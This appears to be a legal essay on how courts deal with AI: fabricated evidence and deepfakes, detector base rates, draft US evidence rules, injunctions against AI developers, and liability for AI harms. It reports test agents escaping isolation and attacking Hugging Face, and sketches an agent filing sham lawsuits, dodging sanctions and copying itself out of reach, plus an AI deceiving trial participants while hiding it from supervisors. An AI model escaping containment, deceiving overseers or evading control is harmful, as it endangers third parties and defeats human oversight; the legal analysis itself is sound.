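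The court asked whether the statement had affected the result and left the police to deal with the officer. The force took the officer off frontline duties and is investigating the officer's conduct in this and other cases. Separately, Derbyshire Police opened a criminal investigation into whether one of its officers had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidence, as Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in June. The force did not name the officer, who may or may not be the same person. By August, several rape convictions were under review and police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause using AI for court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

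AI-detection software would have been little use here. Police officers may properly write a statement from a witness's account, so showing that the victim did not choose the words would not prove that the officer did anything improper. The sentencing judge noticed the style because the officer had asked for melodrama. If the officer had asked for a plain statement that met the guideline, probably nobody would have questioned it. The prompt exposed the officer's purpose, but courts can see a prompt only if someone keeps it and hands it over. Judges could order police to keep and disclose their prompts, much as they keep interview recordings.

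Disclosing that evidence was made with AI does not make it reliable. In Arizona, the sister of Christopher Pelkey, whom Gabriel Horcasitas had shot dead in a road rage confrontation, played the sentencing judge an AI-generated video of her brother. The figure in the video introduced itself as an AI recreation. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but set aside the sentence of ten and a half years, because the judge had relied on an unreliable video. Gibson's sentence was upheld even though nobody had told the judge about the AI. In both countries the appeal depended on whether the judge had used the material.

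AI can also affect evidence without producing any exhibit. In *R v FGD*, a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, it emerged that the complainant had used AI to help her prepare. The trial judge stopped the case because he thought a fair trial was now impossible. The Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal and ordered a retrial, reasoning that the trial process could deal with any unfairness, for instance through cross-examination. According to Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach*, the court also held that neither a person nor a program may coach a witness on the substance of her evidence. The judges thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example", the Law Gazette reported. The documents in this case were on the complainant's phone, but a witness who rehearsed aloud with a chatbot and deleted the conversation might leave no record.

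### What a detector can prove

Better detection software would help less than people might expect, because its value depends on how common fakes are among the recordings it checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine recordings. A court that ran it on 10,000 recordings, 100 of them fake, would get 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so eleven in twelve would be wrong. If the court checked only recordings that someone had given a specific reason to suspect, and half of those were fake, nine warnings in ten would be right.

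A detector's finding that a recording is genuine is also weak evidence once generators have improved enough to fool it often. If the detector catches only 60 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine recordings, out of 100 fake and 100 genuine recordings it clears 40 fakes and 90 genuine ones, so nearly a third of the recordings it clears are fake.

Fake citations are easy to catch because anyone can check them against a public database, and signed recordings come closer to allowing a similar check. Some newer cameras and phones attach a cryptographic signature when they capture a picture, and the signature no longer matches if anyone edits the file. A matching signature can help show that a recording is genuine, but most genuine recordings have no signature, so its absence does not expose a fake. Someone could also produce a signed fake by pointing a signing camera at a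 screen that is playing it.

### The American rules under discussion

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. The jury then decides. Someone who knows the speaker's voice can authenticate the recording by identifying the voice, and a good clone would pass that test.

The federal advisory committee for the evidence rules, made up of judges, lawyers and academics, has considered two changes. One is a draft Rule 901(c), which deals with deepfakes in two steps. First, the party who alleges that AI fabricated an item must produce enough evidence to support that finding. If that party does, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not genuine before the jury can see it. The draft has no legal force. In 2025 the committee decided not to publish it for comment but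 to keep it in reserve in case deepfakes became a real problem in court.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone knows a machine produced, such as a program's reconstruction of a car crash. A human expert's opinion must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. A party can sometimes avoid this test by offering a program's output without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee voted eight to one to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed, and the public could comment from August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and could not take effect before December 2027, because it would still need the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress would have a chance to block it.

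The committee waited on deepfakes because courts had seen very few of them and Rule 901 had handled earlier worries, such as forged social media posts, without an amendment. The cases so far give this decision some support. Kolakowski needed no new rule. In Washington State in 2024, a judge in the murder trial of Joshua Puloka refused to admit a phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. A rule written for the deepfakes of 2025 might also work badly for those of 2030.

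Those who want to act now can answer that courts have identified few deepfakes partly because they would not recognise a good one. *Mendones* shows that judges can catch bad fakes, but nobody knows how many good ones they have admitted. Making a rule is also slow, and keeping a draft in reserve saves only the drafting time. If the committee published Rule 901(c) in August 2027, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

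I think the argument for acting is strongest for jury trials. A judge sitting alone can demand the original file, question the witness and ignore whatever she disbelieves. In a jury trial, Rule 901 lets jurors watch a disputed video before they decide whether it is real, and they may not be able to forget it. The case for Rule 707 is less clear, because it would close a gap but might also encourage parties to offer a program's output without a witness who can be questioned about it.

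### When the real recording gets called a fake

The opposite risk is that once people know convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". Lawyers tried this tactic before generative AI could make convincing video. The lawyer for Guy Reffitt, the first person to stand trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, suggested that images of his client might be deepfakes, but the jury convicted Reffitt.

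In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who had died in a Tesla that was steering itself, wanted Elon Musk to confirm that he had made certain recorded claims about the car's abilities. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember and that, as a famous man, he was a target for deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling", since it would let any famous person disown whatever he had said in public. She provisionally ruled that Musk should answer questions about the statements under oath for up to three hours. That is a good remedy, because it costs little and the person in the recording usually knows whether it is real. Instead of relying on a lawyer's vague suggestion that the recording is fake, that person has to deny it under oath, and a false denial could be perjury.

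Courts already have ways to discourage baseless claims that evidence is fake. Rule 11 covers denials as well as claims, so a lawyer who signs a paper calling a recording fake certifies that the evidence warrants it. A judge can also forbid lawyers to suggest to a jury, without a basis, that evidence is fake. In American federal courts, a party can ask the opponent before trial to admit that a document or recording is genuine. If the opponent refuses without good reason and the party then proves it genuine, the opponent normally pays the cost of the proof. In England, Civil Procedure Rule 32.19 treats a party as accepting that a disclosed document is authentic unless the party gives notice that it wants the document proved at trial.

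The first step of draft Rule 901(c) has the same purpose. Without it, a landlord could call a tenant's genuine recording of his threats a deepfake, and she would have to hire a forensic expert she cannot afford. But the victim of a very good fake may have no evidence against it except his own word, so judges would have to decide whether a sworn, detailed denial is enough to start an inquiry. It probably should be, because a person who swears falsely takes a risk that a lawyer who only hints at fakery does not.

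Judges can make the same mistake as the landlord. The signs of AI-made video in *Mendones* included a flat voice, few expressions and a lack of pauses, but a nervous person reading from a script may show all three, and Parkinson's disease can cause the first two. The looping footage and the unreachable witnesses were much better evidence. A judge who notices only an odd voice or manner should ask to see the witness before deciding.

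## AI developers and AI agents: how far a court's own powers reach

Judge Castel could fine Steven Schwartz in *Mata* because Schwartz had worked on a case before him. He could not have ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from inventing cases, because nobody had sued the company.

A court controls its own proceedings and decides claims that one person brings against another. Only the control of proceedings is inherent power. A judge can use it unprompted, but only to protect the court's own work. To uphold a claim, a judge needs someone who sues, a law that the defendant has broken, and evidence. The judge can then award damages or grant an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), and these remedies can reach far outside the courtroom. So a judge who wants to change how an AI developer (a company that makes or supplies an AI system) trains or tests its models normally has to wait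 for a claim.

### Tracing an AI's acts to a person

A court's power to control its proceedings covers the parties, their lawyers, and outsiders who interfere with a case, for example by bribing a witness or ignoring a subpoena (an order to give evidence or hand over documents). An AI system is none of these, and it has no money to pay a fine or licence to lose. It cannot be in contempt, because contempt requires a person who had no honest belief in what they told the court or who disobeyed a clear order. As Restrepo and colleagues put it, AI has no independent legal agency, so the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents.

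It is harder to say who is responsible for an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human direction at each step. The responsible party could be the user who set the goal, the operator that runs the agent as a service, or the developer of the underlying model. Sometimes one company is all three.

Someone who uses a chatbot to write a brief has to copy the text and file it, and so has a chance to check it. An agent's user may never see the filing. This should make little difference under Rule 11, because a person who lets software file papers in their name without looking at them has made no reasonable inquiry. But it makes contempt and bad faith much harder to prove, because the more steps the agent takes alone, the less its user knows about any false statements. Judge Failla addressed this problem in Feldman's case by finding that he had consciously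 avoided the truth, but his opponent and the judge had both warned him. A first-time user of an agent may have had no warning.

### Whom an injunction binds

Even when a party wins a claim, an injunction generally applies only to people over whom the court has jurisdiction, and only as far as it gives them notice. Rosenbaum (2023), a judge of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, contrasted injunctions with statutes, which can apply to everyone.

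In the US federal courts, Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out whom an injunction binds. The rule, which the Eleventh Circuit quoted in *ADT LLC v. Northstar Alarm Services, LLC*, covers the parties, their "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must have received actual notice of the order.

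The word "agents" on this list means people or companies that act for a party, so it does not cover AI agents. Pasting the order into a program's instructions does not give notice to anyone. The injunction binds the company that runs the program, and if the program keeps doing what the order prohibits, the company has disobeyed.

For AI suppliers that nobody has sued, the most important words are "active concert or participation". The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, explained in 2010 that an injunction covers outsiders who know of it and help a party break it. How much help is enough depends on the facts. In a music piracy case, according to Lexplug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach*, a judge held that the internet company CloudFlare was bound because it knew of the order and kept providing services that helped people reach the banned website. In another case, the Blockowicz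 family won an order requiring some people to remove defamatory posts. When those people ignored it, the family asked the court to enforce it against the company that hosted the posts. Midpage's *Blockowicz v. Williams* records that the trial judge refused. The Seventh Circuit agreed with him because the host had done nothing since the order except leave the posts up.

A developer whose model keeps working for a banned user looks more like CloudFlare than the Blockowiczes' host, because the model produces something new every time the user asks. But the order can bind the developer only if it knows about the order and can tell which account belongs to the banned user.

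### OpenAI's chat logs

A judge can demand a lot of a developer before deciding whether it has broken any law. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, arguing that it copied the newspaper's articles to train its models. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because they might be evidence. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

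Wang was using a judge's power to manage the exchange of evidence, which is part of a court's control of proceedings. If a party disobeys such an order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved, enter a default judgment or hold the party in contempt. In this case, the order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But the power exists only to preserve and produce evidence, so Wang could use it to make OpenAI keep its logs but not to decide what its models may learn from.

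An order of that kind would have to come from the copyright claim. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If they win, the court can forbid further infringement, order the destruction of infringing copies and award damages. The ordinary statutory minimum is $750 per infringed work, or $8.1 billion if all 10.8 million qualified. The number that qualify would probably be smaller, since a collection such as one day's newspaper may count as a single work.

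### Nippon Life and the chatbot's legal advice

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in the federal court in Chicago, is the closest any court has come to considering whether a developer must pay for its chatbot's effects on litigation. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's account. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. When she wanted to reopen it a year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented this. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it replied that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, one of them containing a fabricated citation.

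The judges hearing Dela Torre's cases could penalise her under Rule 11, but that would not affect OpenAI. Nippon therefore sued OpenAI, alleging that it interfered with the settlement, aided her abuse of the legal process, and broke an Illinois statute against practising law without a licence. Dela Torre did not break that statute, because people may represent themselves, but Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who had given her the same help clearly would have.

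OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two grounds require. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because elsewhere in its filings it praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice", but a tool can be useful without knowing anything. Nippon answers that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant, and that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model and knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cites OpenAI's own description of other AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and "going to extreme lengths" to reach it.

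Nippon is right to look at the company's state of mind, but that makes the case harder to prove. Training a chatbot to be agreeable is quite different from intending to break a particular settlement in Illinois, and a program that scans chats for abuse may never have shown this one to a person. A product defect claim would not require proof of intent. Restrepo and colleagues note that a New York court allowed such a claim over an algorithm's design to proceed against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. But product liability mostly covers injury to people and property, and Nippon mainly complains that it had to fight lawsuits.

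The licensing ground may be the best of the three, because it depends less on what anyone intended. Oddly, Nippon relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has had a separate one since 1917 that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 statute the obvious fit. As of October 2026, the judge had not yet decided whether to dismiss the case. If Nippon wins, the court can award damages and could in principle restrict the legal help that ChatGPT gives in Illinois.

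### Amazon and the shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has produced the first appeal ruling on who counts as acting when an AI agent does something. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a trial judge banned the Assistant from Amazon accounts on 9 March 2026, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised it even if its customers had.

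The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The federal statute penalises whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person", however advanced it was (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the customer was the person who had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers.

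They reached that answer by looking at how the software works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the customer's own browser requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant then sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In an earlier case, the company Power Ventures was liable because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

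The decision may therefore not help the many agents that run on their makers' computers and visit websites from there, a possibility the judges left open. They also wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

Their reasoning could cause problems for customers. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals, but they also held that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon does not want its customers to use the Assistant, and Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asked whether Amazon could now sue customers. The judges said only that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users.

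The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon had amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity told the appeal judges something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the allegation is about which computers contact Amazon, it concerns a central point of the ruling. It would also involve the court's power to control its proceedings, since a judge can penalise a party for misleading the court whoever wins the hacking claim. The trial court can still award damages on that claim or, with better evidence, renew the ban.

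### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had told them to. OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so it was easy to say whose agents they were, but harder to say whether the company had broken any law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack" and "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and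 did not watch them properly. He does not try to prove what the agents intended. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

This way of assigning responsibility seems sounder than Nippon's, because a court can judge OpenAI's conduct without deciding whether software can want something. Bonta still has to prove what OpenAI knew and what it failed to do. He must also show a continuing danger, because a judge grants an injunction to prevent future harm, and this attack is over. He therefore relies on other incidents, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give his office the details.

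OpenAI says that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on any of this. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the risky ones. If he wins an injunction, the court could fine the company for contempt each time it breached the order, even though the court has no inherent power over a laboratory's testing. The injunction's usefulness would depend on its wording. "Test your models safely" is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, whereas a ban on internet access for certain tests, or a duty to report every escape within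 a day, is clear. A judge would need technical help to write such terms and probably an independent monitor to check compliance. The order would bind only OpenAI and those who act with it, not other laboratories.

Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted summaries. Now that he has sued, he can ask a judge to order the company to produce the rest, even without a final order. A party that defies an order to produce material risks losing the case.

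### Five hundred claims in forty courts

None of these cases involves an agent that attacks the courts themselves. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to sue 500 companies, and the agent files the claims in 40 federal courts under an invented name.

The filing fee is the first obstacle. It has been $405 a claim in federal court in recent years, so the campaign would cost $202,500. The agent could ask each court to waive the fee, but that requires a sworn statement of poverty, which would be false if the person does not exist. Many federal courts also make people without lawyers file on paper or ask permission to file online. Courts that charge little and accept any filing through a web form are much more exposed to such a campaign.

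If the claims get through, each court receives 12 or 13 of them, too few to look unusual. A judge who becomes suspicious can order the claimant to appear and dismiss the case when nobody does, even if she doesn't know who is behind it. If this takes two hours a claim, the 40 courts spend 1,000 hours in total. If each defendant's lawyer spends ten hours at $300 an hour before the dismissal, the companies lose $1.5 million and have nobody to recover it from.

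A judge can try to find the user through subpoenas to the companies that handled the payment, the email address or the agent. An order like Wang's would matter here because an AI company may delete its logs within weeks. The table shows what each power could then do.

| Power | Whom or what it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Striking out or dismissing | The claims in that court, even if the user is never found | Claims in the other 39 courts; the defendants' costs |
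| Rule 11 | The user who had the agent file | A user nobody can name; the developer |
| Section 1927, wasted costs, Hamid jurisdiction, referral | Lawyers only | Everyone in this example |
| Bad-faith power | The user, once found | A user who did not know what the agent was doing |
| Order requiring permission to file | The named user | New false names; usually other courts |
| Subpoena | Companies that hold records | Deleted records; many foreign companies |
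| Contempt | Anyone who knowingly disobeys a clear order | Everyone until a judge makes such an order |
| Injunction in a defendant's own suit | The user, and anyone who knowingly helps | Nothing happens unless a defendant sues |
| Damages claim against the developer | The developer, if it broke some law | Unsettled, as in *Nippon Life* |

An agent could also exploit the deadline for show-cause orders, which a judge must issue before the claimant drops the case. In federal court a claimant can normally drop a case without permission until the defendant responds, so an agent that files, demands a settlement and withdraws whenever anyone objects would escape most Rule 11 fines. The judge can still use the bad-faith power after the withdrawal, but has to establish more and track down the user.

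No court has charge of all 500 claims. A panel of federal judges can send related cases to a single judge for the stages before trial, but only if someone notices that they are related. Claims in state courts would be outside that system. England is better placed because a High Court judge can make a general civil restraint order, which stops a person from starting claims in the High Court or any county court without permission, though the order must name that person.

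If a judge finds the user and orders him to stop, leaving the agent running is contempt, even if the agent chose each defendant. He has a defence if he cannot stop it, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers he does not control, since courts do not punish people for failing to do the impossible. The judge would then have to turn to whoever supplies the computers or the model. Under the reasoning in the CloudFlare case, a supplier that knew of the order and kept the agent running could also be bound. If the agent runs on a downloaded model and a rented server abroad, the judge may have nobody to notify, and the 40 courts could only go on dismissing its claims one at a time.

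## Deciding case by case or legislating in advance

A legislature could pass one law, such as requiring everyone to prove their identity before filing, that would make it much harder for an AI agent to file 500 claims in 40 courts. Each of the 40 judges can deal only with the dozen or so claims in front of her. But judges had been penalising fake citations for more than two and a half years before the California Senate passed the main bill on the subject. Lawyers and economists have long argued about which problems suit judges and which need rules written in advance, and the record since 2023 is a good test of their arguments.

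### The case for starting with cases

Common law is law that judges build up from one decision to the next. In 1870 Oliver Wendell Holmes praised it because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards", a view that *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) challenges. A judge who works this way sees how people actually behave, and each side has a reason to point out what the other has left out. No committee drafting rules in 2022 would have foreseen that a barrister, Muhammad Rahman, would ask ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real and then give the clerk the printout.

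Judges can also apply duties that already exist. Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, made this point to a conference on internet law in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He noted that many cases involve horses, including disputes over sales and injuries from kicks. A course on "the law of the horse" would still be shallow, because contract law explains the sales and tort law explains the injuries. He advised developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks. He thought lawyers' predictions about technology, including his own, were very likely to be false.

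Easterbrook argued against a separate law for each technology, but he did not oppose legislation. He wanted lawmakers to clarify unclear rules and, because they often get the first version wrong, to choose arrangements that people could easily reverse.

The record mostly supports him. Rule 11 has had its present wording since 2007, and it covered *Mata* without amendment. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 federal opinions in which AI played a part in the arguments. The study found that judges had relied mainly on existing doctrines. Rules written specifically for AI became outdated sooner. Judge Starr's 2023 order told lawyers to check AI text against traditional legal databases, and within months one of them, Westlaw, had added generative AI. Judges deciding cases also get the technology wrong, as the Upper Tribunal did when it called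 ChatGPT "open source".

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and former colleague of Easterbrook's, replied in *The Law of the Horse*. He thought that studying the internet closely would teach something general about regulation. He argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means the design of the software. His account fits the problem of fake citations. A fine works through law and a public reprimand works partly through norms. A filing system that looked up every citation would work through design, and would also catch fake citations from people who have never heard of the fines. But a judge cannot change ChatGPT's design when the only person before her is a lawyer who used it, such as Schwartz.

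Courts can also correct themselves, though at very different speeds. Justice Myers reopened Jisuh Lee's case within months, after learning that she had lied to him. By contrast, the 2003 *Pennie & Edmonds* ruling still required Judge Castel to look for bad faith twenty years later.

The claim that courts act while legislatures debate has held up best. In January 2025 the Civil Justice Council agreed to look at AI. It made recommendations in October 2026, but the rule committee had still not turned them into rules by December. The proposed American rule on machine-made evidence cannot take effect before December 2027. Courts face no such delay, because tort law applies to a new technology automatically, before anyone has passed a statute about it, as *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out.

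### Disputes with too many strands

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked which tasks courts are inherently bad at. He held that the people affected by a trial take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and that a task does not belong in court if it makes this participation meaningless. He called such tasks polycentric, or many-centred.

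One of Fuller's examples is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If the National Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither museum can argue for one painting without knowing what happens to the rest. Fuller compared this to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. In another example, a judge holds a railway negligent because it built no underpass at the crossing where someone was hurt. That crossing is no different from the others on the line, so the ruling implies underpasses everywhere. Building them might kill more people than it would save, for example in blasting accidents, and nobody in court represents the construction workers.

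Whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* exists does not depend on any other question, so an invented case is about as far as a legal question can be from the interdependent problems that Fuller thought courts handle badly. Choosing the penalty involves more interdependence. A severe one may lead firms to ban useful tools, and the way a judge treats one lay litigant affects many others who cannot afford a lawyer and are not before the court. But Fuller thought that almost every case has some interdependent elements, and that courts reach their limit only when these predominate.

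They would probably predominate in an order about how a laboratory tests its models. Suppose the judge in California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in banned internet access during certain tests. OpenAI might then discover a dangerous ability only after releasing the model. Competitors not bound by the order might pull ahead by testing more freely. Companies that a less tested model could attack would also have an interest, but only California and OpenAI would present arguments.

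Fuller's alternatives for such problems were direction by a manager and agreement among those affected. He also thought judges could deal with some hidden complications by treating precedents flexibly and revising them as new cases revealed the problem, though this depends on new cases arising.

### The case that happened to come first

Schauer challenges Holmes by arguing that a judge who announces a rule decides a whole class of later cases with only one of them in front of her. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a hurricane last week makes an insurance buyer overestimate the chance of another. The first example also anchors later estimates, even when people know about the effect, and its striking features shape what they look for in other cases. The judge also has to decide this case today, so she will be drawn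 to whatever rule gives the right result in it.

Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official had won a libel award over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The U.S. Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of libel law, needed to stop Southern juries from using such awards as punishment. It held that public officials must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. No other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. Schauer says the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule without the facts of this case, though he does not say the rule is wrong.

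*Mata* had a milder effect of the same kind. The lawyers cited cases a chatbot had invented and kept defending them, and the court orders that followed concentrated on whether a chatbot had written the text. Those orders did less about real cases cited for points they don't support, which a quick check that the case exists would miss. The Upper Tribunal's form, which also covers whether the authority supports the point, came more than two years later, after judges had seen many more cases.

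Schauer suggests that judges can protect themselves by announcing narrower rules, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The drawback is that companies whose agents run on their own computers still do not know how the law applies to them, because the judges left that question open.

Sherwin, replying in *Judges as Rulemakers*, found these points about bias very persuasive but thought Schauer's verdict on the common law might be too severe. Legislatures also react to vivid events. Ramakrishnan notes that recent American bills and statutes on AI liability mostly address harms that chatbots have allegedly already caused, such as suicides. Courts at least have a built-in remedy, because a steady supply of cases reduces the influence of any one case.

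### Who knows, who can pay, who gets caught

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay after they cause harm with making them follow safety rules beforehand. He found that the better choice depends on four things: whether the authorities or the people creating the risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

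Shavell (2008) gives the reasoning in symbols in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of precaution for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. If the company has to pay *h* after every accident, its own expected cost is that same sum, so it takes the right amount of care without being told how. This breaks down if the company cannot pay *h* or has to pay only some of the time. If the chance that it has to pay after an accident is *q*, damages must rise to *h/q* to have the same effect.

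All four conditions suit liability fairly well when a lawyer files a fake citation. He knows which tool he used and whether he read the cases. He can usually pay a few thousand dollars, which lay litigants living on state benefits, like the Olsens, could not. His opponent has a reason to look up the case and the means to do it. The system costs little to run because the judge already has the parties and the papers in front of her.

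By this formula, costs orders on their own deter too little. If a fake costs the other side $3,000 to deal with and half of all fakes go unnoticed, damages should be $6,000, but an English wasted costs order or an American fee award can cover only the loss that the misconduct caused. A Rule 11 penalty payable to the court, or a referral, can make up the difference. Lawyers are therefore subject to both liability and regulation, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally best because regulators know too little and wrongdoers sometimes escape or cannot pay.

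If an advanced AI system caused an accident that killed 10,000 people, the harm would be about $100 billion, since American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, said in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. A developer with that much cover and another $40 billion of its own would lose everything once 5,000 people had died, and would have no financial reason to prevent the other 5,000 deaths. Many companies may have no cover for AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies.

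The maker of an AI system can also escape a lawsuit more easily than a lawyer can. It may be impossible to trace the system to its maker, and in the worst case the courts might not be working.

Knowledge is the most disputed condition. A developer knows its own models better than any agency does, which favours liability. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that development is so opaque that outsiders can hardly check a company's safety claims. Developers can also lack knowledge. OpenAI says it did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face told it.

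The cost of running the system favours liability, since lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors cost money every year. But Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, which reduces the saving, and the saving is tiny beside $100 billion anyway. Two of the four conditions, the ability to pay and the chance of escape, therefore point strongly towards rules set in advance.

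### Paying for the near miss

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe. He concludes that courts should award them earlier, for accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Weil would start with strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to activities it considers abnormally dangerous, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Shavell explains an advantage of strict liability over negligence. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing, however much of the risky activity it does, so it does too much. Under strict liability, it pays for every extra accident.

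Weil's second element is punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives and coerces people into joining while hiding this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

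Existing law would not allow the punitive damages Weil proposes. Juries can normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks would be impossible to prove in most AI cases. The award would also be 200 times the actual loss, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss are constitutional. Weil answers that state courts could drop the malice requirement themselves, and that punitive damages have always been meant to deter where ordinary damages do not. These answers deal better with the malice requirement than with the constitutional limit, which state courts cannot change.

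A harder question is whether a jury can estimate the risk of something that did not happen. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent, the award would drop from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. He told AXRP that juries' errors are acceptable as long as they don't consistently lean in one direction. But Schauer gives a reason to expect that they will, since jurors who have just heard from the victims of a frightening failure will probably think such failures more common than they are.

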